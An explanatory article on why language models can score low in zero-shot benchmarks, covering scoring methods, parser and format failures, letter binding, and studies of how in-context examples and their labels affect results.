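# Why Language Models Score Low Without Examples, and Whether Giving All Models the Same Examples Makes Comparisons Fair

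## What does it mean to test a language model with or without examples?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The text given to the model is called the prompt. Whoever runs the test has to decide what the prompt contains besides the question, and one long-standing choice is whether to include a few examples, which are questions of the same kind with their answers. Some models score far higher with examples. The reason is often unclear, and researchers disagree about whether giving every model the same examples makes a comparison fair.

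### The same question with and without examples

Take the task of sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Without examples, the whole prompt could be this:

```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: I checked my watch four times in the first hour.
Sentiment:
```

With two examples it becomes:

```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: A warm, funny script, and not a minute too long.
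Sentiment: positive

Review: The plot falls apart as soon as the train leaves.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I checked my watch four times in the first hour.
Sentiment:
```

The usual definitions come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In a *zero-shot* test, the model gets an instruction and a question but no solved examples. A *one-shot* test adds one solved example, and a *few-shot* test adds several. A *k-shot* test has k solved examples, so the second prompt above is two-shot. Each solved example is an *in-context example*, which papers also call a demonstration, an exemplar or a shot.

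GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which typically gave Brown and colleagues room for ten to a hundred examples. They drew these at random from the task's training set for each test question. Later practice uses fewer examples. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a testing standard for multiple-choice questions, prescribes five hand-picked examples per task, with the right answers spread evenly over the answer labels.

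Testing a model with or without examples doesn't change its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Fine-tuning does change them, and typically takes thousands of labelled examples or more. An in-context example is only text placed before the question, and it has no effect beyond that prompt. Brown and colleagues thought the zero-shot setting was "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may struggle to guess the format.

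### Three kinds of model

A *base model* has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. A scoring program that accepts only a name would mark this output wrong, even though its first three words are the correct answer.

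An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further to follow instructions and answer in conversation. Lambert's example is Tülu 3 405B, which responded to the same words with Bush's name and dates in office, and stopped. A *reasoning model*, a type that appeared around the start of 2025, has had training that leads it to write out long working before it answers. A test that checks only the first token after "Answer:" therefore suits reasoning models badly.

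Researchers often build these differences into their tests. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares two versions of one model, and gives the base version three examples and the instruction-tuned version none, because base models do not reliably follow instructions without examples. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models had to list four properties of a concept. When base models were given one example, the parsing step failed to find four properties in more than half of their outputs, so the researchers used three examples.

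Not every base model needs examples. According to *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-8B solved 97.65% of the school arithmetic problems in the benchmark GSM8K with no examples and 92.95% with some. Llama-3B improved with examples, from 56.71% to 73.92%. These figures count a problem as solved if any one of twenty attempts is right, so a model that has trouble with the answer format can still get full credit when its other nineteen attempts are unreadable.

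### Scoring by probability

There are two common ways to turn a model's behaviour into a mark. In *log-likelihood scoring* the model writes nothing. The testing program computes how probable the model makes each option as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation. For a prompt x and an option y that consists of m tokens, it is

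$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The option's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the option's earlier tokens.

What counts as "the option" is a separate decision. In the *letter format* the prompt lists the options with labels, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
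A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
C. nitrogen
D. hydrogen
Answer:
```

In the *cloze format* the prompt stops after the question, and the program appends the full text of each option in turn:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
Answer:
```

The model never sees the competing options in a cloze test, so, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out, their order cannot affect the result. (There is also a hybrid, which lists the options without letters and scores their full texts.)

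Cloze scoring can favor short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Suppose a model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.30, "carbon" 0.40, and "dioxide" 0.60 after "carbon". "Carbon dioxide" then has a probability of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, which is lower than oxygen's. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens puts carbon dioxide ahead, with about −0.71 per token against −1.20. Some testers divide by characters or bytes instead. Others subtract the log-probability that the option has after a bare "Answer:" with no question. This adjusts for how common some phrases are in any text. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) warns that plain cloze scoring confuses a likely phrase with a likely answer. No correction makes cloze scoring work for questions with "none of the above" among their options.

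The letter format avoids most of this but requires the model to match its answer to a label. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open base model, on the easy half of ARC, a set of school science questions. It scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% with letters, about what guessing would give. After reading the model's outputs on related tests, they attributed the low letter scores to a failure to follow the format. The order reverses for Llama-3 8B, a stronger model. Gu and colleagues cite two published scores for it on the harder half of ARC, 78.6% with letters and 60.2% in the cloze format, both with 25 examples in the prompt.

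Gu and colleagues also followed a single model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark in 57 subjects, its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens of training text, while its cloze score already gave a usable signal. For a good part of its training, the model therefore had some of the knowledge, but a letter test could not detect it. Solved examples alone were not enough to fix this. The OLMES prompts contain five of them, yet the weakest eight of the fifteen models tested were still close to chance with letters on the harder ARC questions.

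Log-likelihood scoring suits base models because it limits them to the given options, so a model that would have produced rambling text still gets a score. But the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore scores open-weight models by log-likelihood and closed ones by what they write. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than a hundred languages, makes a similar split between base and instruction-tuned models. Scores in the same results table can therefore come from different kinds of test.

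### Scoring what the model writes

In *generated-answer scoring*, the model writes freely, a program called a *parser* finds the final answer in the output, and a rule compares it with the correct one. The prompt usually specifies a fixed closing phrase that the parser can search for. The standard parser for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options, looks for "answer is" and a letter from A to J. According to *ABCD* (2026), if that search fails, a fallback accepts a stand-alone capital letter from the same range, which could be the English word "A" or "I".

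The *parse failure rate* is the share of outputs in which the parser finds no answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured it for instruction-tuned models in zero-shot tests, with prompts that told each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. On multiple-choice questions, most medium and large models had rates near zero. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, the parser found no answer in more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's outputs and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's.

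Some of the outputs that a parser can't read are wrong anyway. When a second language model judged the same outputs by their meaning, it showed that parse failures had lowered Llama-3 70B's score on those problems by 29 percentage points, so at most about half of its unreadable outputs were correct. The comparison rule can also reject a correct answer that the parser has read successfully. Gemma-3 4B almost never broke the format when it had to answer from a passage, but it still lost 30.8 points there, often because its answers were too wordy for a rule that compares strings.

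Testers also differ in how they score unreadable outputs. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), which tests small models on mathematics, records "wrong answer" and "extraction failure" separately but counts both as incorrect when calculating accuracy. *ABCD* picks an option at random when the model gives no answer. If 20% of outputs on four-option questions can't be parsed, picking at random raises accuracy by five percentage points on average, compared with counting those outputs as incorrect.

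### Chance level

A model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. The *chance level* is the score that random guessing would reach on average: 50% with two options, 25% with four. A score of 60% therefore means different things on different benchmarks. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe a common adjustment, which takes a score y and a chance level b (both between 0 and 1) and computes

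$$\frac{y-b}{1-b}$$

with anything negative set to zero. Chance then becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. On this scale 60% comes out as 0.20 with two options and about 0.47 with four.

A model that writes its answers can score well below chance. Guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%, but if 40% of the model's outputs are unreadable and counted as wrong, its average falls to 15%.

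### What a rise in the score could mean

WebQuestions is a set of factual questions that GPT-3 had to answer from memory, in its own words. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. Its score was 27.1 points lower with no examples than with many, and this gap is its *zero-shot shortfall* on the benchmark.

The examples were other questions from the training set, with other answers, so a few dozen of them are unlikely to have taught the model the facts being tested. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the same model gained only about 7 points. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data, and that the examples helped it adapt. But they also gave GPT-3 tasks where the prompt does supply something new, such as using a made-up word in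 a sentence after a single definition. They deliberately define zero-shot and few-shot in a way that leaves open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from training. A score that rises with examples could mean that the model learned something or that the examples clarified what the tester wanted.

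## How can a model that knows the answer score low without examples?

A model has to get through several steps before its answer counts, and working out the answer is only one of them. Take this invented zero-shot prompt:

```
Answer the question. End with "Final answer:" and a letter.

Question: A train leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes.
When does it arrive?
A. 15:35
B. 16:15
C. 16:25
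D. 16:35
```

The trip takes an hour and 35 minutes, so the correct answer is 16:15, option B. Suppose the testing program stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, searches the output for the exact words "Final answer:" and reads the letter that comes next. None of these outputs would get any credit:

| Step that fails | Output | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the task | `E. 17:05 Question: A bus leaves at 9:10 and` | The model continued the exam paper |
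| Working out the answer | `95 minutes is 1 hour 55, so it arrives at 16:35. Final answer: D` | The arithmetic is wrong |
| Choosing the label | `It arrives at 16:15. Final answer: C` | Right time, wrong letter |
| Writing in the required format | `It arrives at 16:15.` | No closing phrase and no letter |
| Finishing in time | `An hour has 60 minutes, so 95 minutes is` | The token limit cut the output off |
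| Being found by the parser | `It arrives at 16:15. **Final answer**: B` | The asterisks for bold type break up the phrase that the parser looks for |

All six outputs scored zero, although only one contains an arithmetic mistake and three of the others give the right time.

### Continuing the question instead of answering it

Base models only continue text, and in ordinary text an answer doesn't always follow a question. An exam paper continues with the next question, and a forum post continues with what its writer has already tried. If a base model is given an exam question asking what time it will be 95 minutes after 14:40 and it writes another exam question, it is doing what it was trained to do. The output doesn't show whether it could have worked out the time.

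Some base models fail to answer much more often than others. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured how often open base models answered a question at all, with and without a template that presents the question as a user's message to an assistant. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of all the models without it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models worked best with no template, and answered every question that way. The template contains no solved example, so a change of framing alone can get some base models to answer more often. A zero-shot comparison of DeepSeek-V3-Base with Qwen2.5 without the template would therefore partly measure how often each model answers at all.

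Lambert holds that base models contain a lot of ability that next-token prediction does not bring out as answers, and that much of the later training extracts it. (Lambert thinks this account fits light further training better than the compute-heavy training of the newest models.)

### Knowing the answer but not its letter

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* uses the term *multiple choice symbol binding* for matching an option to its letter, and proposes a way to measure it. Four options can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, and a model that binds well should pick the same option text in every order, whatever letter that text has. The measure rewards only consistency, so a model that always picks the same wrong text still scores high.

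In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the eight weakest base models scored close to chance on the harder ARC questions when answering with letters, but above chance in the cloze format. The strongest model, Llama3-70B, did worse in the cloze format, scoring 69.0% compared with 93.7% with letters, so its error rate was nearly five times as high. Each format produces misleadingly low scores for some models, so the OLMES standard calls for running both and keeping the higher score.

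The format can also change how far apart two models seem to be. Gu and colleagues cite two published scores for Llama3-8B, 60.2% in the cloze format and 78.6% with letters. The same sources list Llama2-13B at 59.4% and 67.6%, respectively. Llama3-8B therefore leads by less than one point in the cloze format but by eleven with letters, even though both sources put 25 examples in the prompt.

A cloze test hides the competing options and favors likely phrases, so the difference between a model's letter and cloze scores reflects more than binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolates binding with a task that has almost no other difficulty. The prompt tells the model that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists four colors with letters. The test moves the right answer through all four positions, so a model that always answers "A" would score 25%.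 Without the options, every model tested produced the right color every time. Most also gave the right letter nearly every time, but some did not, and the letter format is the only remaining explanation for their errors.

They then ran the task on saved versions of OLMo 7B from different points in its training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from about chance to nearly 100%, while it still did badly on harder benchmarks. The ability to answer by letter seems to develop quite suddenly, and separately from knowledge of any subject.

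Tokenization can also create a mismatch between the label in the list of options and the letter after "Answer:". Most models encode a "B" at the start of a line and a "B" after a space as different tokens, so Gu and colleagues put a space in front of every label.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for binding inside two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activations. Using the activations right after the last option, a probe could already predict which option the model would choose. To test whether those activations encoded the option's position or its letter, they shuffled the letters and left the option texts in place. The probe could still identify the chosen option's position but not its letter, which became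 readable only near the point where the model answers. These models therefore seem to choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards, so they could choose the right option but give the wrong letter. The experiments did not measure how often this happens.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, with three examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B gave nearly all of its probability to the letter it chose. Without examples it did not, but its accuracy was about the same because they compared only the probabilities of the four letters. If the model had to write its answer instead, a word such as "The" could be more probable than any of the letters, and a program that read only the first token would find no answer. The same model could therefore score almost as well without examples as with them under log-likelihood scoring, but much worse without them under generated-answer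 scoring.

### A copied placeholder and a 50-token limit

In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) found two large format failures while reproducing a method by Li and colleagues that skips or repeats some of a model's layers depending on the question. The original prompt included the instruction "output ONLY the final answer directly, formatted strictly as \boxed{ANSWER}". The typesetting command `\boxed` draws a box, and mathematics benchmarks often use it to mark the final answer. The test also stopped every output after 50 tokens.

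In 43.8% of its outputs, Qwen3-8B wrote `\boxed{ANSWER}`, leaving the placeholder word ANSWER where its own answer should have been. Other models began to explain their working and reached the 50-token limit before they had boxed anything.

Westerhoff and colleagues then tried other prompts on 10,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. One of these prompts kept the original wording and added a single solved example, "What is 1+1?", with the answer `\boxed{2}`. All figures are percentages:

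| Model | Correct, no example | No box, no example | Copied placeholder, no example | Correct, one example | No box, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 16.3 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 19.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 0.4 | 43.8 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 98.2 | 0.2 | 34.8 | 38.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 19.2 | 0.0 |

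This is very clear evidence, because a model can't learn competition mathematics from 1+1. Qwen3-32B scored 19 points below LLaMA-3.2-3B, a model about a tenth of its size, without the example and almost 16 points above it with the example. LLaMA-3.2-3B already had hardly any trouble with the format and gained nothing.

Qwen3-8B still got some of these questions wrong after it stopped copying the placeholder. It had copied the placeholder on 43.8% of questions, but its score rose by only 11.6 points when it stopped. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about a quarter of the affected questions right.

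Formatting problems can also mislead researchers. Under the original prompt, Westerhoff and colleagues traced the layer-skipping method's gains to repaired answer formats, and they got larger gains by making the same change to the layers for every question.

The example did not cure Qwen3-32B completely. It often started to reason anyway, and 38.6% of its outputs still had no box. Westerhoff and colleagues kept the example and raised the token limit. These are the results for the easiest and the hardest of their five difficulty levels, with 500 questions in each:

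| Token limit | Easiest: correct | Easiest: no box | Hardest: correct | Hardest: no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63.2% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 75.2% |
| 512 | 71.4% | 0.4% | 15.4% | 61.6% |
| 1,024 | 71.6% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 34.6% |

A short output limit lowers scores most on hard questions, because they need longer working. A tester who saw only the 50-token results would conclude that the model can barely do the hardest level.

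Fifty tokens is an extremely low limit, but higher limits can cause the same problem when the questions are hard enough. In *ATLAS* (2025), a difficult science benchmark, one model had more than 8% of its answers cut off, and another had more than 10%. Models had to answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, and whenever a model reached an answer, its JSON was valid.

### Answers in the wrong form

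Even an output that ends in time may lack the marker that the parser needs. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) found that most of its extraction failures on MATH came from a missing final box, and few from the program that reads the mathematics inside the box. On GSM8K, under 0.1% of its outputs were unreadable, but the parser for that benchmark tries four patterns in turn: a number after four hash signs, a boxed number, a number after "the answer is", and finally the last number that stands alone anywhere in the output. The last pattern can pick up the wrong number, so a failure rate near zero does not show that the parser read every answer correctly.

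A model can also include the answer marker but put the wrong thing inside it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models had to keep a running sum and put a single whole number between two answer tags. Qwen3-8B sometimes put the full calculation there, as in "39 + 51 = 90". The prompts had clear format instructions and solved examples, so examples don't always prevent this error. Smaller models broke the format more often.

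Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found an extreme case of the effect of model size. In their zero-shot test on the harder ARC questions, the parser found no answer in 97.6% of outputs from the smallest EuroLLM model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 0.0% for the 9-billion-parameter version.

Training data may partly explain the low scores. Lambert gives the example of two popular open mathematics datasets. NuminaMath puts its final answers in a box, and MetaMath puts them after "The answer is:". Training on both can make a model worse than training on one. According to Lambert, strong models can work with several formats but generally do best in one, and a benchmark that uses a different one puts them at a disadvantage.

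Some outputs that a parser can't read would be unclear to a human reader too. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that its parser failed on 1.3% of a sample of 500 responses. It classifies the failures as several contradictory answers (47%), answers buried in thousands of tokens (31%) and endless repetition (22%). But 1.3% of 500 is only six or seven responses, so these percentages mean very little if they come from that sample. The paper describes these as real failures of the models but leaves them out of its accuracy figures. If the model is at fault, it would make more sense to count the output as wrong.

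At the other extreme, a scoring program can reject outputs that any person would accept. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Most problems require a list of answers, which the scoring program compares with the correct list line by line. If a model writes the heading "Answers" above an otherwise perfect list, every answer moves down a line and the list can score zero.

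Sánchez and colleagues scored the outputs before and after light repairs, such as removing item numbers and unpacking lists that the model had written on one line. Their score combines exact matches with character overlap. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 61.0 to 75.1, and the open model GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 49.6 to 56.4 and overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed at 52.2 because its outputs needed no repair that affected the score. The contest had only 14 tasks, so that change of order could easily be noise. The gains of about 14 points are harder to dismiss, since the repairs left the content of the outputs unchanged, and they show that strong models still lose points over formatting in 2026.

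### The score as a product

The steps can be put into a formula. Let T mean that the model takes the task as the tester meant it, R that it works out the right answer, and A that the scoring program accepts what it writes. Then

$$\text{score} = P(T) \times P(R \mid T) \times P(A \mid T, R)$$

The second factor is the chance that the model answers correctly when it has understood the task. The last is the chance that a correct answer is accepted, which combines the effects of the label, format, length limit and parser.

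Here is an example with invented numbers for two models, before and after someone fixes the prompt and the parser:

| | Task understood | Right answer, given that | Accepted, given both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Model B, before | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Model A, after | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Model B, after | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

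Model B knows the subject better throughout, but it scores 17 or 18 points lower than the other model before the fix and about 15 points higher after it, though neither model has learned anything about the subject. A tester who sees only the 0.48 can't tell which factor is low, because a model that understands the task and follows the format but doesn't know the material would get the same score (0.98 × 0.49 × 0.99).

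The formula leaves out lucky guesses. A model that has misunderstood the question, or attached the wrong letter to its answer, can still pick the correct option. If p is the product above and g is the chance that an output is marked correct despite a failure at some step, the score becomes p + (1 − p)g. With four options and random guessing after a failure, g is 0.25. Model A then starts at 0.74 and model B at 0.61, so guessing narrows the gap between their scores.

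Dependence between the steps is a bigger problem. The product itself allows for it, because each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. But the "after" rows raise two of the factors and assume that the chance of a right answer stays the same. Model B went from understanding 80% of the questions to 98%. If the extra 18% are harder than the rest, 0.85 is too high. If model B gets none of them right, its score after the fix is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.99 = 0.67, which is about level with model A's, so the large reversal disappears.

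Real models fail more often on harder material. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the parser found no answer in Llama-3 8B's output for 0.1% of the harder ARC questions and 25.2% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rates for Apertus 70B were 0.1% and 21.2%.

A change that gets more answers accepted can also make the answers worse. On their hardest level, Westerhoff and colleagues found a fixed change to the layers of Qwen3-32B that made it box an answer straight away. Only 16.2% of the modified model's outputs had no box, compared with 34.6% for the unmodified model with 1,024 tokens. But the modified model got only 12.6% of the questions right, while the unmodified model got 37.0% because it reasoned first. Reasoning first had the opposite effect in the linguistics contest's open competition for small models, which had a 30-minute time limit. Thirty-three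 teams tried it, and on average it lowered their scores because it used up time and made the answers harder to extract. None of the top six teams kept it.

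## What do examples in the prompt tell a model?

The boxed "1+1" in Westerhoff and colleagues' prompt could show a model the form of an answer and very little else. Most in-context examples carry more information. Suppose a prompt has no instruction and consists of these three lines:

```
A warm, funny script, and not a minute too long. -> positive
The plot falls apart as soon as the train leaves. -> negative
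I checked my watch four times in the first hour. ->
```

The two solved lines tell a reader four things:

- which task the tester means (judging the reviewer's opinion, rather than naming the film's genre)
- which labels count ("positive" and "negative", so "bad" would be marked wrong)
- what form the answer takes (one lower-case word after the arrow, with no explanation)
- how inputs map to answers (praise goes with "positive" and complaints with "negative")

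The task, the labels and the form together specify what the tester wants. A model that can already judge film reviews needs nothing more, and an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative? Answer in one word" could give it the same information. Only the mapping from reviews to labels could teach a model how to do the task, and here it adds nothing if the model knows what "positive" means. The mapping would matter if the labels were "foo" and "bar", or if the tester had an odd rule, such as calling every review that mentions time negative.

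### Showing that one word is enough

LAMBADA is a set of passages with the last word removed. A model has to supply that word, which usually requires using the whole passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that it ends after one more word. After "Alice went to visit her friend", a base model may put some probability on "Bob" and some on "in", because the sentence could continue with "in hospital". Researchers partly fixed this by banning common words that continue a sentence.

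Brown and colleagues used examples instead. They turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank exercise, with a gap at the end, an arrow and the missing word, and put solved exercises before the test passage. GPT-3's results were:

| | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2% | 3.00 |
| One-shot | 72.5% | 3.35 |
| Few-shot | 86.4% | 1.92 |

Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct text, so the correct word had a probability of about 33% on average with no examples, 30% with one and 52% with several. The examples could show the model that exactly one word was wanted, and probability moved from longer continuations to words that end the sentence. They couldn't supply the missing word, because they came from other passages.

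With a single example, the fill-in-the-blank format did worse than the zero-shot prompt at every model size. Brown and colleagues suggest that models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The smallest model never did, and even with many examples it scored almost 20 points below its zero-shot result. The zero-shot prompt used a different format, so this comparison changes both the number of examples and the layout. A model that doesn't recognise the pattern also has to process an unfamiliar layout.

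### Examples with the wrong labels

If examples mainly specify the task, wrong labels should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets, 16 of them classification and 10 multiple choice. They used six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, and normally put 16 examples in the prompt. (GPT-3 and one other large model ran on only six of the datasets, to save money.)

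They scored six models in two ways each and counted every combination as a separate model, for a total of 12. The *direct* method scores each label by its log-likelihood given the input, as is standard. The *channel* method does the reverse, giving the model a label and measuring how probable the input text is after it.

They then damaged the examples in different ways. The illustrations here are invented:

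| Examples in the prompt | Illustration | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the right set | A warm, funny script → negative | 0 to 5 points below correct labels |
| Random English words as labels | A warm, funny script → wave | Direct: 5 to 16 points below random labels. Channel: 0 to 2 points |
| Unrelated text, random labels | The car park shuts at nine → positive | 3 to 16 points below random labels in three of the four cases tested |
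| Texts without labels | A warm, funny script | About as low as with no examples, or lower |

Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the label set with random words lowered scores far more under the direct method, because the model then has to produce a label that isn't in the prompt. In the channel method, the model only takes the label as input, which would explain why random words hardly affected scores there.

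Random labels are a weak test when there are only two possible labels, because about half will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a small model with extra training on prompts full of examples, kept 92% of its gain over zero-shot in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice, but its classification performance fell by nearly 10%.

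A tester can therefore get close to a few-shot score without any labelled data by pairing real inputs with random labels. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's ability without examples can be much greater than its zero-shot accuracy suggests. They also note that such examples may not help at all if the model hasn't learned the link between inputs and answers in training.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) is a direct reply. It fits a straight line to the accuracy of a model as the share of correct labels changes,

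$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

where s is the percentage of examples with correct labels and β₁ is the number of points the model loses for each percentage point of labels that become wrong. Across 17 classification datasets, β₁ averaged about 0.31 with the direct method. With two labels, random labelling makes about half of them wrong, so a slope of 0.31 means a loss of some 15 points. That is a lot more than the loss that Min and colleagues reported.

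The average slope also hides large differences between datasets. The slope was slightly negative on some and 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. The lowest slopes came from tasks that the models could barely do, and a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose when the labels in its examples are wrong. This weakens the earlier result, because Min and colleagues acknowledge that several of their direct models were close to guessing on many datasets. They also report that GPT-J lost almost 14 points on one set of financial news. However, the reply confirms that the channel method is less sensitive to wrong labels.

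*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* proposes a second measure, which asks how much of a zero-shot shortfall depends on correct labels:

$$\frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 50% with no examples, 68% with randomly labelled examples and 74% with correctly labelled ones. Correct labels account for 6 of the 24 points gained, so the measure is 6/24 = 0.25. The other three quarters of the gain came from something else.

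Newer work mostly finds that labels matter, but how much depends on the setting. In *Learn to Select* (2025), reversing the labels did more harm in sorting positive from negative reviews than in sorting subjective from objective sentences. Reversing "positive" and "negative" contradicts the plain meaning of the words, while the difference between subjective and objective is more subtle. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) finds that wrong labels do the most harm when they are plausible. Accuracy was 13.2 points lower when all the wrong labels pointed to the same rival answer than when they were spread over several. Its prompts contained examples similar to the item being classified, and a model may simply copy the label of a close match. That would make each label matter more than it does among randomly chosen examples.

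### Working out which task the tester means

Why would an example with a wrong label help at all? Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer an answer. To continue a document well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. A short biography often goes from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, and a model trained on many biographies learns that pattern. Now consider this prompt:

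```
Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Marie Curie was
```

"Polish" and "a physicist" would both be true, but the first two lines make it likely that the tester wants nationalities. GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

Write θ for a possible task, S for the solved examples, x for the new question and y for an answer. In simplified form, the account is

$$P(y \mid S, x) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid x, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid S, x)$$

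$$P(\theta \mid S, x) \propto P(S, x \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

The first line averages the model's answers over all the tasks the tester might mean, weighted by how probable each task is. The second line is Bayes' rule, which gives a task a higher probability if it was likely from the start or if it would have produced the examples in the prompt.

This example uses invented numbers and only two possible tasks. Before any examples, the model gives the nationality task a probability of 0.2 and the occupation task 0.8. The correct nationality has a probability of 0.9 if the task is nationalities and 0.1 if it is occupations. The names are equally likely in both tasks. After "Albert Einstein was German", the weights are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for nationalities and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for occupations. Dividing by their sum gives the nationality task a probability of 0.18/0.26 = 0.69. The probability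 of "Polish" is then 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.65.

| Solved examples | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model's knowledge of Marie Curie is the same in every row. When it is clear that the answer should be a nationality, the model gives "Polish" a probability of 0.9. But without examples, it would answer "a physicist" and get no credit.

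A wrong label can help, by the same arithmetic. "Albert Einstein was Indian" is false, but "Indian" is still far more likely to appear in a list of nationalities than in a list of occupations. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001, the line favors the nationality task by 20 to 1, stronger evidence than the 9 to 1 from the true statement. A random English word in place of a nationality would favor neither task.

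Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the right task becomes the most probable one as the number of examples grows. The evidence in each example has to outweigh a penalty for the abrupt jump to the next example. Biographies rarely go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a prompt that does is less probable under any task the model has learned. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per jump.

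Xie and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial text generated from five hidden patterns. The models could use examples of those five patterns but failed on patterns absent from their training text. In some settings, accuracy fell with the first few examples and recovered with more. The researchers attribute the initial drop to the distracting structure of the prompt. They note that GPT-3 also did better without examples on several datasets, including LAMBADA, where it scored lower with one example than with none.

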